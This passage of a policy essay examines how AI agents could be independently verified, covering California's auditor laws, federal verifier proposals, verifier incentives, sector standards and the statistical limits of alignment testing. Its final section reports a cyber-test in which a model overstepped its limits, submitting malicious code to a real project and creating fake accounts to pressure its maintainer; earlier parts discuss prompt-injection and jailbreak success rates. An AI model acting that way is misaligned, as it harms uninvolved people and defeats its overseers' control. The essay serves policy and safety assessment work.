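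The safe harbour also appeals to the wrong companies. It would attract large developers, which already have reason to be careful because they can be sued, but not small vendors. A vendor worth only $20 million has an expected liability of $400,000 for the same accident, and it wouldn't pay $2 million to remove that.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Neither law requires any company to have its AI assessed. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, expressly leaves companies free to develop, deploy or operate AI without hiring an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney calls it a "voluntary flexible framework."

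SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop application requirements for IVOs, criteria for approving them, and procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency has to consider whether an IVO has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from a company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Grounds for losing approval include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

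In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the safe harbour did not return. A court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one, which seems better than treating every audit as a complete defence or giving it no credit.

Much of Fathom's design is missing from the enacted law. The agency sets criteria for verifiers, but the law sets no safety outcome that AI systems must reach and creates no state-backed certificate. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report what its assessments found, so the state may not learn whether the assessed systems are safe.

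The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes an earlier, more ambitious version in which a seven-member commission would have published two levels of standard. The lower would have covered compliance with state law, and the higher would have identified systems that substantially exceeded it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every field that uses AI. The enacted law has no commission, but it requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

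AB 1405 regulates the auditors by requiring them to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a companion-chatbot operator has the suicide-prevention protocol California requires, but it might not include testing whether a customer can trick the refund agent into paying $400. The registry may therefore leave out much of the voluntary market.

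Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a system that they helped to design or run.
- They may not assign someone who had a significant role in the audited subject matter at the client within the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.
- They may not punish employees who report violations to the state.

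The final rule on jobs is weaker than an earlier one, which would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. Accountants can meet most of the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

Each audit report must describe the results, any deficiencies and anything the auditor could not examine. It goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. An auditor registers by supplying information about its business and methods, so registration is not proof of quality. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor after a complaint.

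SB 813 and AB 1405 may matter most as preparation for later audit requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in July that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, although several bills had included one. SB 53, the state's disclosure law for frontier developers, lost its yearly audit requirement before it passed. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules about who may conduct audits and how, rather than a lack of interest. The two laws supply some of those rules, and they will give any future legislature that wants compulsory audits a list of auditors to start from.

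### The two federal texts

Two proposals in the US House of Representatives would go further and require some developers to hire an IVO. The first is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The second is Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22. Both cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so neither would require an assessment of the shop's refund agent.

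| | June draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| How often | Twice a year | A report at least every six months |
| Other audits | None | A yearly compliance audit for developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
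| Who licenses IVOs | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What the public sees | The Center's summaries of findings across all audits | A summary and a redacted copy of each report |
| IVOs' liability for catastrophes | Only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | The same |
| State laws it would block | Laws specifically about developing AI models | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
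| Expiry | After three years | None |

Under either federal text, the IVO would have to assess whether a developer's framework was adequate, including the safety limits the developer set for itself. The Illinois auditor has a narrower task and doesn't have to judge whether those limits are sensible.

Both texts define the outcome that IVOs must check for. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how large and how likely each is. On a simple reading, a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster would be acceptable for a model with expected benefits above $100 billion. The definition also leaves open whose benefits count. If the developer's profits count, the most profitable models could be allowed to pose the greatest risks.

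The July text gives a fuller timetable for reports. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate. If an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, the IVO must report that within seven days.

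An IVO could not stop a release itself under the July text. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Private bodies would therefore make the technical judgements while the state kept the power of coercion, as Hadfield and Clark intended.

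Neither text gives developers a safe harbour from lawsuits. The immunity belongs to the IVO, because a single catastrophe could cost more than any assessor is worth, and few firms would enter the market without immunity. But the immunity also removes most of the financial penalty for a careless assessment.

The July text would probably override the Illinois audit requirement, though the word "new" leaves it arguable whether existing laws are covered. It would instead require a similar yearly audit, including for some developers that Illinois exempts. California's two laws would probably remain in force under either text, because they put duties on auditors and not on developers.

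Congress has enacted neither proposal. The June text is a discussion draft, and the July text still has blanks for its bill number and committee. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

A company that can choose its verifier may choose the least demanding one, and strict verifiers then lose business to lenient ones. The threat of losing government approval is supposed to prevent this, but its effect depends largely on what the government rewards and punishes.

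Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied this problem in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) using evolutionary game theory, in which participants gradually copy the most successful strategies. In their model, AI companies choose whether to behave safely, and private regulators choose whether to invest in checking properly. Companies can also choose to behave safely only when they face a regulator that checks properly.

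"Both Eyes Open: Vigilant Incentives Help Regulatory Markets Improve AI Safety" compares two ways for a government to pay private regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. This tends to fail because companies that face a good regulator behave safely, so the regulator has nothing to catch and isn't paid. A "vigilant" incentive pays regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have found.

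In a simplified version with invented numbers, the reward is 10 and a careful check costs 4. A careful verifier catches all unsafe behaviour, so its clients behave safely, while a careless one spends nothing and catches nothing, so its clients behave unsafely. The government later discovers a share *d* of the failures that careless verifiers miss.

| | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Careful verifier earns | 0 − 4 = −4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
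| Careless verifier earns | 0 | 10(1 − *d*) |

A verifier paid a bounty always profits more from being careless. Under a vigilant incentive, it profits more from being careful if *d*, the share of missed failures that the government discovers, is above 0.4. If the government discovers only one in ten, the reward has to be more than 40 to make care more profitable. The scheme therefore works only if the government discovers verifiers' mistakes reasonably often.

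The June federal draft would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the required safety. That could punish an honest verifier whose client ignored its warnings, and it would give verifiers a reason to avoid the riskiest developers. The July federal text makes an exception if the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer failed to carry it out. This is much closer to a vigilant incentive, because it protects verifiers that report dangers while still penalising those that miss them.

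In Bova, Di Stefano and Han's model, the government rewards the regulators, but under California's law and both federal texts the assessed company can pay the assessor. A careless verifier then saves money on checks and may also attract more clients. Suppose leniency is worth $3 million a year to a verifier whose licence is worth $20 million in future profits. The yearly chance of losing the licence must be above 15 per cent to make leniency unprofitable. A government can't make the risk that high by waiting for disasters. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting it order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. California's laws rely more on complaints and on what auditors report about themselves.

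Changing who pays would address the problem more directly, and experiments in other industries suggest that it can change what auditors report. A June 2026 policy framework from Anthropic recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. The government could also assign verifiers at random, but companies would then lose the choice that is supposed to drive competition.

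If there are only two or three verifiers, the government may hesitate to revoke a licence because developers would have few others to hire. Having many verifiers makes revocation a credible threat but lets developers shop around more easily. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", so a shortage is the more likely problem for the next few years.

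### Fragmentation and neglected harms

The Business Software Alliance (2025) also opposed AB 1405. Industry critics often object that state schemes of this kind cause fragmentation. If ten states each approved verifiers under their own criteria, a vendor selling its refund agent nationally might need ten assessments of the same software, and the extra nine would add expense but probably reveal few new problems.

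Fathom proposes that states recognise one another's standards, as they do with driving licences. SB 813 takes a small step in that direction by requiring the agency, where practicable, to follow existing audit standards and accept reports prepared for similar requirements. But mutual recognition creates a new race to the bottom, because a verifier could seek approval in the least demanding state and then work everywhere. States would therefore need a common minimum standard. A federal licence would avoid both differing state standards and the race to the bottom, but one agency's mistakes could then affect the whole country.

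The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, supports outside assessment in principle but is wary of how governments might design it. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the group warns that a poor scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a New York City audit law for hiring software that seems to have been too narrow to change much.

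These warnings apply to the American texts in different ways. SB 813's original safe harbour risked protecting companies, and the legislature removed it. The federal texts are more open to the charge of neglect, because their IVOs would look only for catastrophes and not for harms such as an agent wrongly rejecting 10,000 job applicants. There is also "little agreement around key risks", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which makes it hard for a government to state the outcomes that verifiers should check.

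### Why Britain began with the assessors

In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered supporting three ways to improve the quality of assessors: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It chose to begin with certifying or registering professionals.

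The reason was that the field was immature. For much of AI, experts have not yet agreed on standards for judging firms or on methods worth certifying. A profession can agree much sooner that its members should disclose conflicts of interest, understand how AI systems fail and refuse work beyond their competence. The department therefore planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as a basis for later certification or registration. It also promised £11 million for research into new methods of assurance.

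This order makes sense if good methods are the scarcest resource, since a government that licenses verifiers too early may officially endorse tests that don't work. The drawback is delay. Britain's plan neither requires companies to be assessed nor licenses verifiers, so for now a vendor with a dangerous agent can ignore it. California has taken a middle position, with legal duties for auditors from 2029 but none for the companies they might audit. The federal texts would start the duties soonest, but officials would have to recognise a competent verifier before the profession has agreed on what competence means.

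## The objection that each sector needs its own alignment standard

AIUC-1 applies the same requirements to a retailer's agent as to a bank's, and the EU's AI Act has one list of requirements for high-risk systems in very different fields. Critics of such general standards argue that nobody can judge whether an agent is aligned without knowing where it is used. Alignment depends on which intentions are legitimate, and that depends on laws and professional duties that differ between a hospital and a shop. If the critics are right, a general standard will be either so vague that almost any agent can pass or so specific that it is wrong for most of them.

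### One agent in a hospital, a bank and a shop

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that books, moves and cancels appointments and exchanges messages with the people they are for. A hospital uses it for patient visits, a bank for meetings with advisers and a shop for deliveries.

Suppose an AI agent receives a message from someone who has felt faint since the morning and wants to move today's appointment to next week. A shop's or bank's agent should move it. If a hospital's agent does the same for a heart patient, it has followed the request exactly and may have contributed to a death. All three agents would get full marks on a test that scored how often they carried out users' requests.

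| | Hospital | Bank | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Protect the patient's health | Protect the customer's money and report suspected crime | Deliver what it sold |
| Privacy | Even the name of a clinic can reveal an illness | Some reports to the government are secret from the customer | Addresses and purchases need protection |
| Acceptable refusal | May decline to give medical advice, but not to pass on a symptom | May refuse to act until customers prove who they are | May decline most requests outside its job |
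| Handover to a person | Within minutes for a possible emergency | At once for suspected fraud | Usually by the next working day |
| Costly error | A missed emergency | A missed report of fraud | A missed delivery |

Some of these differences are matters of law. In the United States, when a customer reports an unauthorised electronic payment, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. If the agent treats that report as a request to see an adviser next month, the bank may miss the deadline and break the law. US banks must also report suspected money laundering to the government without telling the customer. A shop's agent should answer questions about a delayed payment fully, but a bank's agent that did the same could reveal such a report and cause the bank to commit an offence.

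The tolerable rate of error differs even more. Suppose an employee's time to read a message costs $5. The agent should pass a message on if *p* × *L* is greater than 5, where *p* is the probability that the message is serious and *L* is the loss if nobody reads it. With a loss of $50 in the shop, $5,000 in the bank and $5 million in the hospital, the agent should pass on messages when *p* is above these levels:

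- shop: 1 in 10
- bank: 1 in 1,000
- hospital: 1 in 1,000,000

The bank's and the hospital's agents should therefore pass a message with a 1 per cent chance of being serious to a person, but the shop's agent should not. With a threshold of one in a million, the hospital's staff would have to read almost every message, so the hospital might sensibly decide not to let the agent handle messages about symptoms at all. No single pass mark for escalation could suit all three buyers.

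### How FDA handles medical software that changes

Supporters of sector standards can also point out that some regulators already deal with software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. A manufacturer must generally apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI that improves with new data, this could mean a new application for every update.

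FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts, which the agency kept in FDA's 2025 edition:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, and whether software will make them automatically.
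2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the changes keep the device within its intended use. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

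*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The paper reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

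A similar plan for the scheduling agent could let its vendor adopt a newer base model if the agent still relayed, say, 99.9 per cent of 10,000 test messages about emergencies. This would be stricter than AIUC-1, which doesn't require an outsider to agree to the pass mark before the model changes. But the FDA wants a plan to contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A new base model may change an agent's behaviour in hundreds of ways, and the model's developer, not the agent's vendor, decides when to release it.

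The plans are also still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 had a plan. More than half of those 28 were in radiology, where a fixed set of images with known diagnoses makes new and old versions easier to compare than they would be for a system that talks with patients.

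### Medicine's unfinished rules for generative AI

The FDA has less experience with the technology behind most agents. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The agency published a discussion paper on such devices in August, but the paper is not draft guidance, and the comment period did not close until October 19.

FDA proposes to rank the risk of generative AI-enabled medical devices by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists four levels of software activity: giving information, directing a user's action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting with full autonomy. FDA is also considering tests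 inspired by clinician credentialing, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*. A device would first answer standard test questions and then, for example, run alongside real clinical work without affecting it.

The proposals depend partly on the setting of use. FDA would assess the finished device rather than the base model. Functions for patients may need tighter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognise a mistake (*FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). So even within one hospital, the right standard for an agent may depend on whether patients or clinicians read its messages.

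Much of FDA's framework for generative AI medical devices isn't specific to medicine. A bank or a shop could also rank its agents by how independently they act and how much harm an error would do. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby with members in every industry, supports this structure for devices. FDA also suggests that a base-model developer could voluntarily file information about its model once, for many device makers to cite. Each product would still get its own review, but the shared file is close to what supporters of a common standard want.

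FDA's authority also does not cover the scheduling agent, because US law excludes software for hospital administration, including appointment scheduling, from the definition of a medical device. The agent might become a medical device if it began to judge how urgent a patient's symptoms were, but Covington points out that the discussion paper leaves this boundary unclear. Relying on sector regulators could therefore leave many hospital agents with no regulator that checks them before use.

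### How carmakers update approved cars

Vehicle regulators, by contrast, require a carmaker to hold a certificate for its system of managing software updates, under UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply. Before sending an update to cars on the road, the carmaker must work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved, such as braking. If it does, the carmaker may need to get the approval extended first. The car must be able to return to the earlier software or reach a safe condition if an update fails halfway.

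The FDA approves particular changes in advance, while under the UN rule regulators mainly check that the carmaker can recognise which changes matter. The UN approach would be easier to apply to agents, because nobody has to predict the next base model. But it relies more on the vendor's judgement, and a vendor can't always tell which of an agent's behaviours a new model has changed.

### Newsom's veto and California's later laws

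Governor Gavin Newsom made the best-known political case for judging AI by its setting when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

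Newsom objected to using a model's size and cost to decide who must comply. He did not ask for a separate standard for each sector, and he agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe happened. His argument is persuasive for harms that depend on an agent's job, such as a missed emergency. It is weaker for an agent that could break into a hospital's computers, because that agent is dangerous whether a hospital or a shop uses it.

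California has not consistently followed one principle. In the same month as the veto, Newsom signed AB 3030, which requires health providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages about appointments are exempt. The hospital's scheduling agent could therefore become subject to the disclosure rule mid-conversation, if a patient moved from asking about appointment times to asking about test results.

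A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the disclosure law for frontier developers. Whether it applies depends on the computing power used to train a model, and its heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue. He also signed a law on companion chatbots, which applies based on how a system is used. SB 813 and AB 1405, the 2026 laws on AI auditors, apply to assessors across sectors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability. That request is closer to the idea behind SB 1047 than to Newsom's reasons for rejecting it.

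### How one safety standard spread across industries

Supporters of a common standard reply that industries can share a core and adapt it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, is a good precedent. Its first edition appeared in parts between 1998 and 2000.

The standard deals with safety functions, such as opening a valve before a tank bursts. Engineers estimate the risk without the function, decide how much risk is tolerable and calculate the reduction they need. If a tank would otherwise burst once in 20 years and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years, the function must cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it can fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed.

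IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that operate continuously or more than once a year, it expresses the target for each level as dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
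| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Industries then wrote their own versions for refineries and chemical plants (IEC 61511), railways (IEC 62279), machinery (IEC 62061) and nuclear power stations (IEC 61513). These share most of the core standard's method, in which engineers identify hazards, set a target for each safety function and check it throughout the system's life.

The car industry changed more. ISO 26262, published in 2011, replaced the SILs with four automotive levels, from A to D. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often drivers are in situations where it could arise (1 to 4) and for how hard it would be for the driver to regain control (1 to 3). In effect, the scores are added, and a total of 7 gives level A while a total of 10 gives level D, the strictest. Steering that suddenly jerks to one side at motorway speed would score 3, 4 and 3,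 which gives level D. If most drivers could hold the car straight, the total would fall to 9 and the level to C.

Controllability also applies to agents. An employee who approves every refund above $100 can correct the agent's mistakes, much as a driver can correct a car's. If the shop removes this approval step, the requirements for the agent should become stricter.

The precedent also shows some limits of a common core. Aviation already had its own software standard and kept it. The car industry's version appeared more than a decade after the original. Automotive safety levels don't correspond exactly to SILs, so a part approved for a factory doesn't automatically qualify for a car.

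The failure rates come mostly from hardware, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure. For software, IEC 61508 relies largely on prescribed methods of development and testing, few of which suit a model that learned its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) includes an annex on applying IEC 61508 to AI. A follow-up specification with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

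### A common core for agents

Some properties seem desirable in any agent, whoever uses it. The table separates what a common standard could require from what a sector profile (a supplement for one industry) would have to add.

| Property | Common requirement | What the sector adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within permissions | Makes no tool call beyond its authority | What the agent may do, and any emergency exceptions |
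| Stops when told | Halts promptly and lists unfinished work | Who may stop it, and what state it should leave behind |
| Reports failures honestly | Never gives its operator a false account | Deadlines, and what customers may learn |
| Resists hostile instructions | Doesn't obey commands hidden in messages or files | Who has authority, and which outside messages need a response |

The sector profile would also settle questions that need different answers in different sectors, such as whose interests come first and how many emergencies an agent is allowed to miss.

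American and Singaporean authorities are moving towards this arrangement. NIST launched a programme for agents in February 2026. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST will support general technical standards and research on agents' security and identity, and will hold listening sessions on obstacles in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury notes that these sectors include finance.

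NIST has also begun a profile for critical infrastructure, based on its general framework for managing AI risk. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, give agents that respond autonomously to cyberattacks as an example of what it will cover. They want the profile to address fail-safe operation and predictable behaviour, and to reconcile the terms that different fields use. The profile will help operators state their requirements to vendors, but it is not a certification standard. It also covers industries as different as energy, water and transport (ANSI, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026), so a water company may still need something narrower.

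In Singapore, IMDA's framework for agents applies across the economy. In November 2025, the country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed its own guidelines on AI risk, which also cover agents. Both could therefore apply to a bank there, although neither is a certification standard.

### Whether the common properties keep their meaning

The four properties can require different things in different sectors. In an emergency, many hospitals let staff open records they could not normally see, and review the decision afterwards. If an agent had the same power, staying within its permissions would include using this emergency access properly. The common requirement still works, because it refers to whatever permissions the hospital has granted.

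Stopping is harder to define. Suppose an agent is moving 40 appointments and an employee tells it to stop after it has cancelled 25 and rebooked ten. That leaves 15 people without an appointment. In a shop they will miss a delivery, but in a hospital they may drop off the list without anyone noticing. The hospital probably needs the agent to rebook those patients or give their names to a person before it halts. Functional safety engineers have faced this problem before, since a train can usually stop when something fails but an aeroplane has to keep flying. A common standard could require the agent to reach a safe state within a set time and let each profile define that state.

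A common standard also needs to define honesty narrowly, as not deceiving customers, because a rule that required full disclosure wouldn't work in every sector. The bank's agent can tell a customer that it can't discuss the delay, but it mustn't invent a technical fault.

Resistance to outsiders' instructions is the hardest requirement to standardise across sectors. If a patient's daughter asks a hospital's agent to cancel her father's appointment, the agent should refuse because she has no authority to cancel it. But if she writes that he has collapsed, the agent must pass the message on. A general test that gave credit for ignoring outsiders could reward the wrong behaviour here. The common standard has to require agents to refuse outsiders' unauthorised instructions but still take account of the information they send.

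One standard can cover all four properties across sectors if it refers to details that each sector supplies. A certificate for the common core alone means little, because an assessor can't check that an agent respects the right limits until someone has set them. IEC 61508 assigns a SIL to a safety function in a particular system, so it makes no sense to advertise software as "SIL 2" by itself. A certificate for an agent should likewise name the sector profile that the assessor used.

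An agent may also behave well in one setting and badly in another. It might refuse every improper request from shoppers but give in to a frightened patient. Assessors would then have to repeat some of the core tests for each profile, which would reduce the saving. If the core assessment cost $600,000 and each profile $400,000, separate assessments for three sectors would cost $3 million, and a shared core would reduce that to $1.8 million. Repeating half of the core work in the second and third sectors would bring the total to $2.4 million.

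### Who would set the limits

To write the profiles, someone would have to choose the numbers. Suppose the hospital receives two messages about emergencies a day and decides that it can tolerate missing one every 100 years. That is about one miss in 73,000 emergencies and, as an hourly rate, is within SIL 1, the least demanding level for industrial equipment. A language model is unlikely to be that reliable by itself, so the hospital would need other safeguards, such as a separate filter for urgent words and an instruction to patients to phone in an emergency. Only someone answerable for patients' safety can legitimately decide what rate is tolerable.

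Even an experienced regulator can find it difficult to decide what limits to set. Lenz points out that the FDA's discussion paper gives manufacturers of generative AI no method for setting the requirements that pass marks should follow from. Covington adds that the agency has not specified how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk. A sector regulator has the authority to set limits and can see reports of past failures, but it may not work out those limits any sooner than a general body would.

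Shops are subject to consumer-protection authorities, but no regulator like FDA approves their software. A vendor that sells to shops would probably choose its own limits, as vendors do under AIUC-1, unless the common standard set defaults. The defaults could depend on the consequences of failure. BBB National Programs' *Advancing Security and Accountability in Agentic AI Systems* recommends levels of oversight based on a system's real-world impact. The organisation runs certification programmes and would like to help develop them for agents, but its proposal has the advantage of covering businesses outside any regulated sector.

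Sectors can also be subdivided almost indefinitely. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop for their own use. This may be justified, but if teaching hospitals need different rules from commercial device makers, a standard for "the health sector" is already too general. As the number of profiles grows, fewer assessors will know each one well.

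### Agents that work in several sectors

An AI personal assistant might book a hospital appointment, pay the bill from a bank account and order a dressing gown. Many prominent agents, including all 30 that Staufer and colleagues studied, are general-purpose products of this kind. If standards existed only for individual sectors, it would be unclear which one such an agent had to meet.

Applying the strictest profile everywhere would not work well. The shop's customers would have to wait while an agent treated each message as a possible emergency, and "strictest" has no clear meaning when one sector requires disclosure and another requires secrecy.

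It would be better for the profile to follow the task. When the assistant connects to the hospital's booking system, the hospital's rules would apply, and the hospital's software could enforce some of them by refusing certain requests. The assistant's vendor would need a certificate for the common core and for each profile it wanted to use. A hospital could turn away an agent without the health profile, as a card network can turn away a shop that doesn't meet its security standard.

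The assistant's memory can also carry information between sectors. Suppose the assistant learns from the hospital that its user has cancer, and later mentions this to a shop while asking for a quick delivery. The hospital properly disclosed the information to its patient's assistant, and the shop did nothing wrong by receiving it. A health regulator would look at the hospital's system and a consumer regulator at the shop's, but neither would normally test what the assistant carries from one to the other. The common core therefore has to include a rule on moving information between tasks, though the profiles must determine which information is sensitive.

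## Whether tests can show that an agent is aligned

Even after a sector agrees how many missed emergencies or wrong refunds it can tolerate, an assessor has to find out whether an agent stays within that limit. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and a certificate is only as reliable as those tests. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such tests as "still nascent". Unlike a test of hacking skill, which shows what a model can do, an alignment test has to show what the model will do when it gets the chance to misbehave.

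### What 5,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an assessor sends the clothing shop's refund agent 5,000 invented claims and the agent handles every one correctly. It may still have a rare fault that didn't appear in 5,000 tries. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean run of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor can reject any rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound:

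(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 5,000 tests, the bound is 0.06 per cent, or 60 failures in 100,000 conversations. A shop that handles 2,000 claims a day could therefore still see about 440 failures a year. If 100 vendors each submitted an agent that failed at exactly this rate, about five agents would pass every test.

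Showing that an agent rarely fails takes many tests. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, an assessor needs 3,000 tests without a failure. The hospital that could tolerate one miss in 73,000 emergencies would need about 219,000 such tests, all of them about emergencies. A single failure in 5,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 60 to about 95 in 100,000.

The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 50 basic scenarios and software turns each into 100 variations, the agent may pass or fail all 100 variations of a scenario together. The 5,000 tests then carry about as much information as 50, and the bound rises to about 6 per cent.

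Repairs cause a similar problem. If the vendor fixes the faults that testers find and the agent then passes the same 5,000 tests, the assessor knows that the repairs worked on those cases. But the vendor has seen the tests, so the bound doesn't apply and the assessor would need a new set.

### Customers and attackers the tests leave out

The 3/*n* formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of the conversations the agent will have. Suppose the assessor writes every test in English, but 10 per cent of the shop's customers write in Polish and the agent mishandles a fifth of their claims. The overall failure rate is about 2 per cent, more than thirty times the bound, and another 50,000 tests in English wouldn't reveal the problem.

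Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the new model's abilities and safety, includes some tests built from conversations that the company's earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. In a note added six days after the model's release, it also acknowledged that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

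An attacker chooses the inputs, so no random sample can represent an attack. According to the same card, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to plant hostile instructions in material it reads, up from 96.23 per cent for an earlier model. If each attempt independently had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts and an 88 per cent chance in 1,000. A real attacker can also learn from each refusal, then try a message that worked on one shop against every other shop with the same agent.

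A more useful measure is how much effort an attack takes. In some of its tests against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals), OpenAI allows the attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. A certificate that mentions resistance to attack should likewise state how much effort the attackers were allowed, because "no successful attacks" could mean that they tried for an afternoon or for a month.

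### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model. The exercise involved a simulated network, but the model had open internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm.

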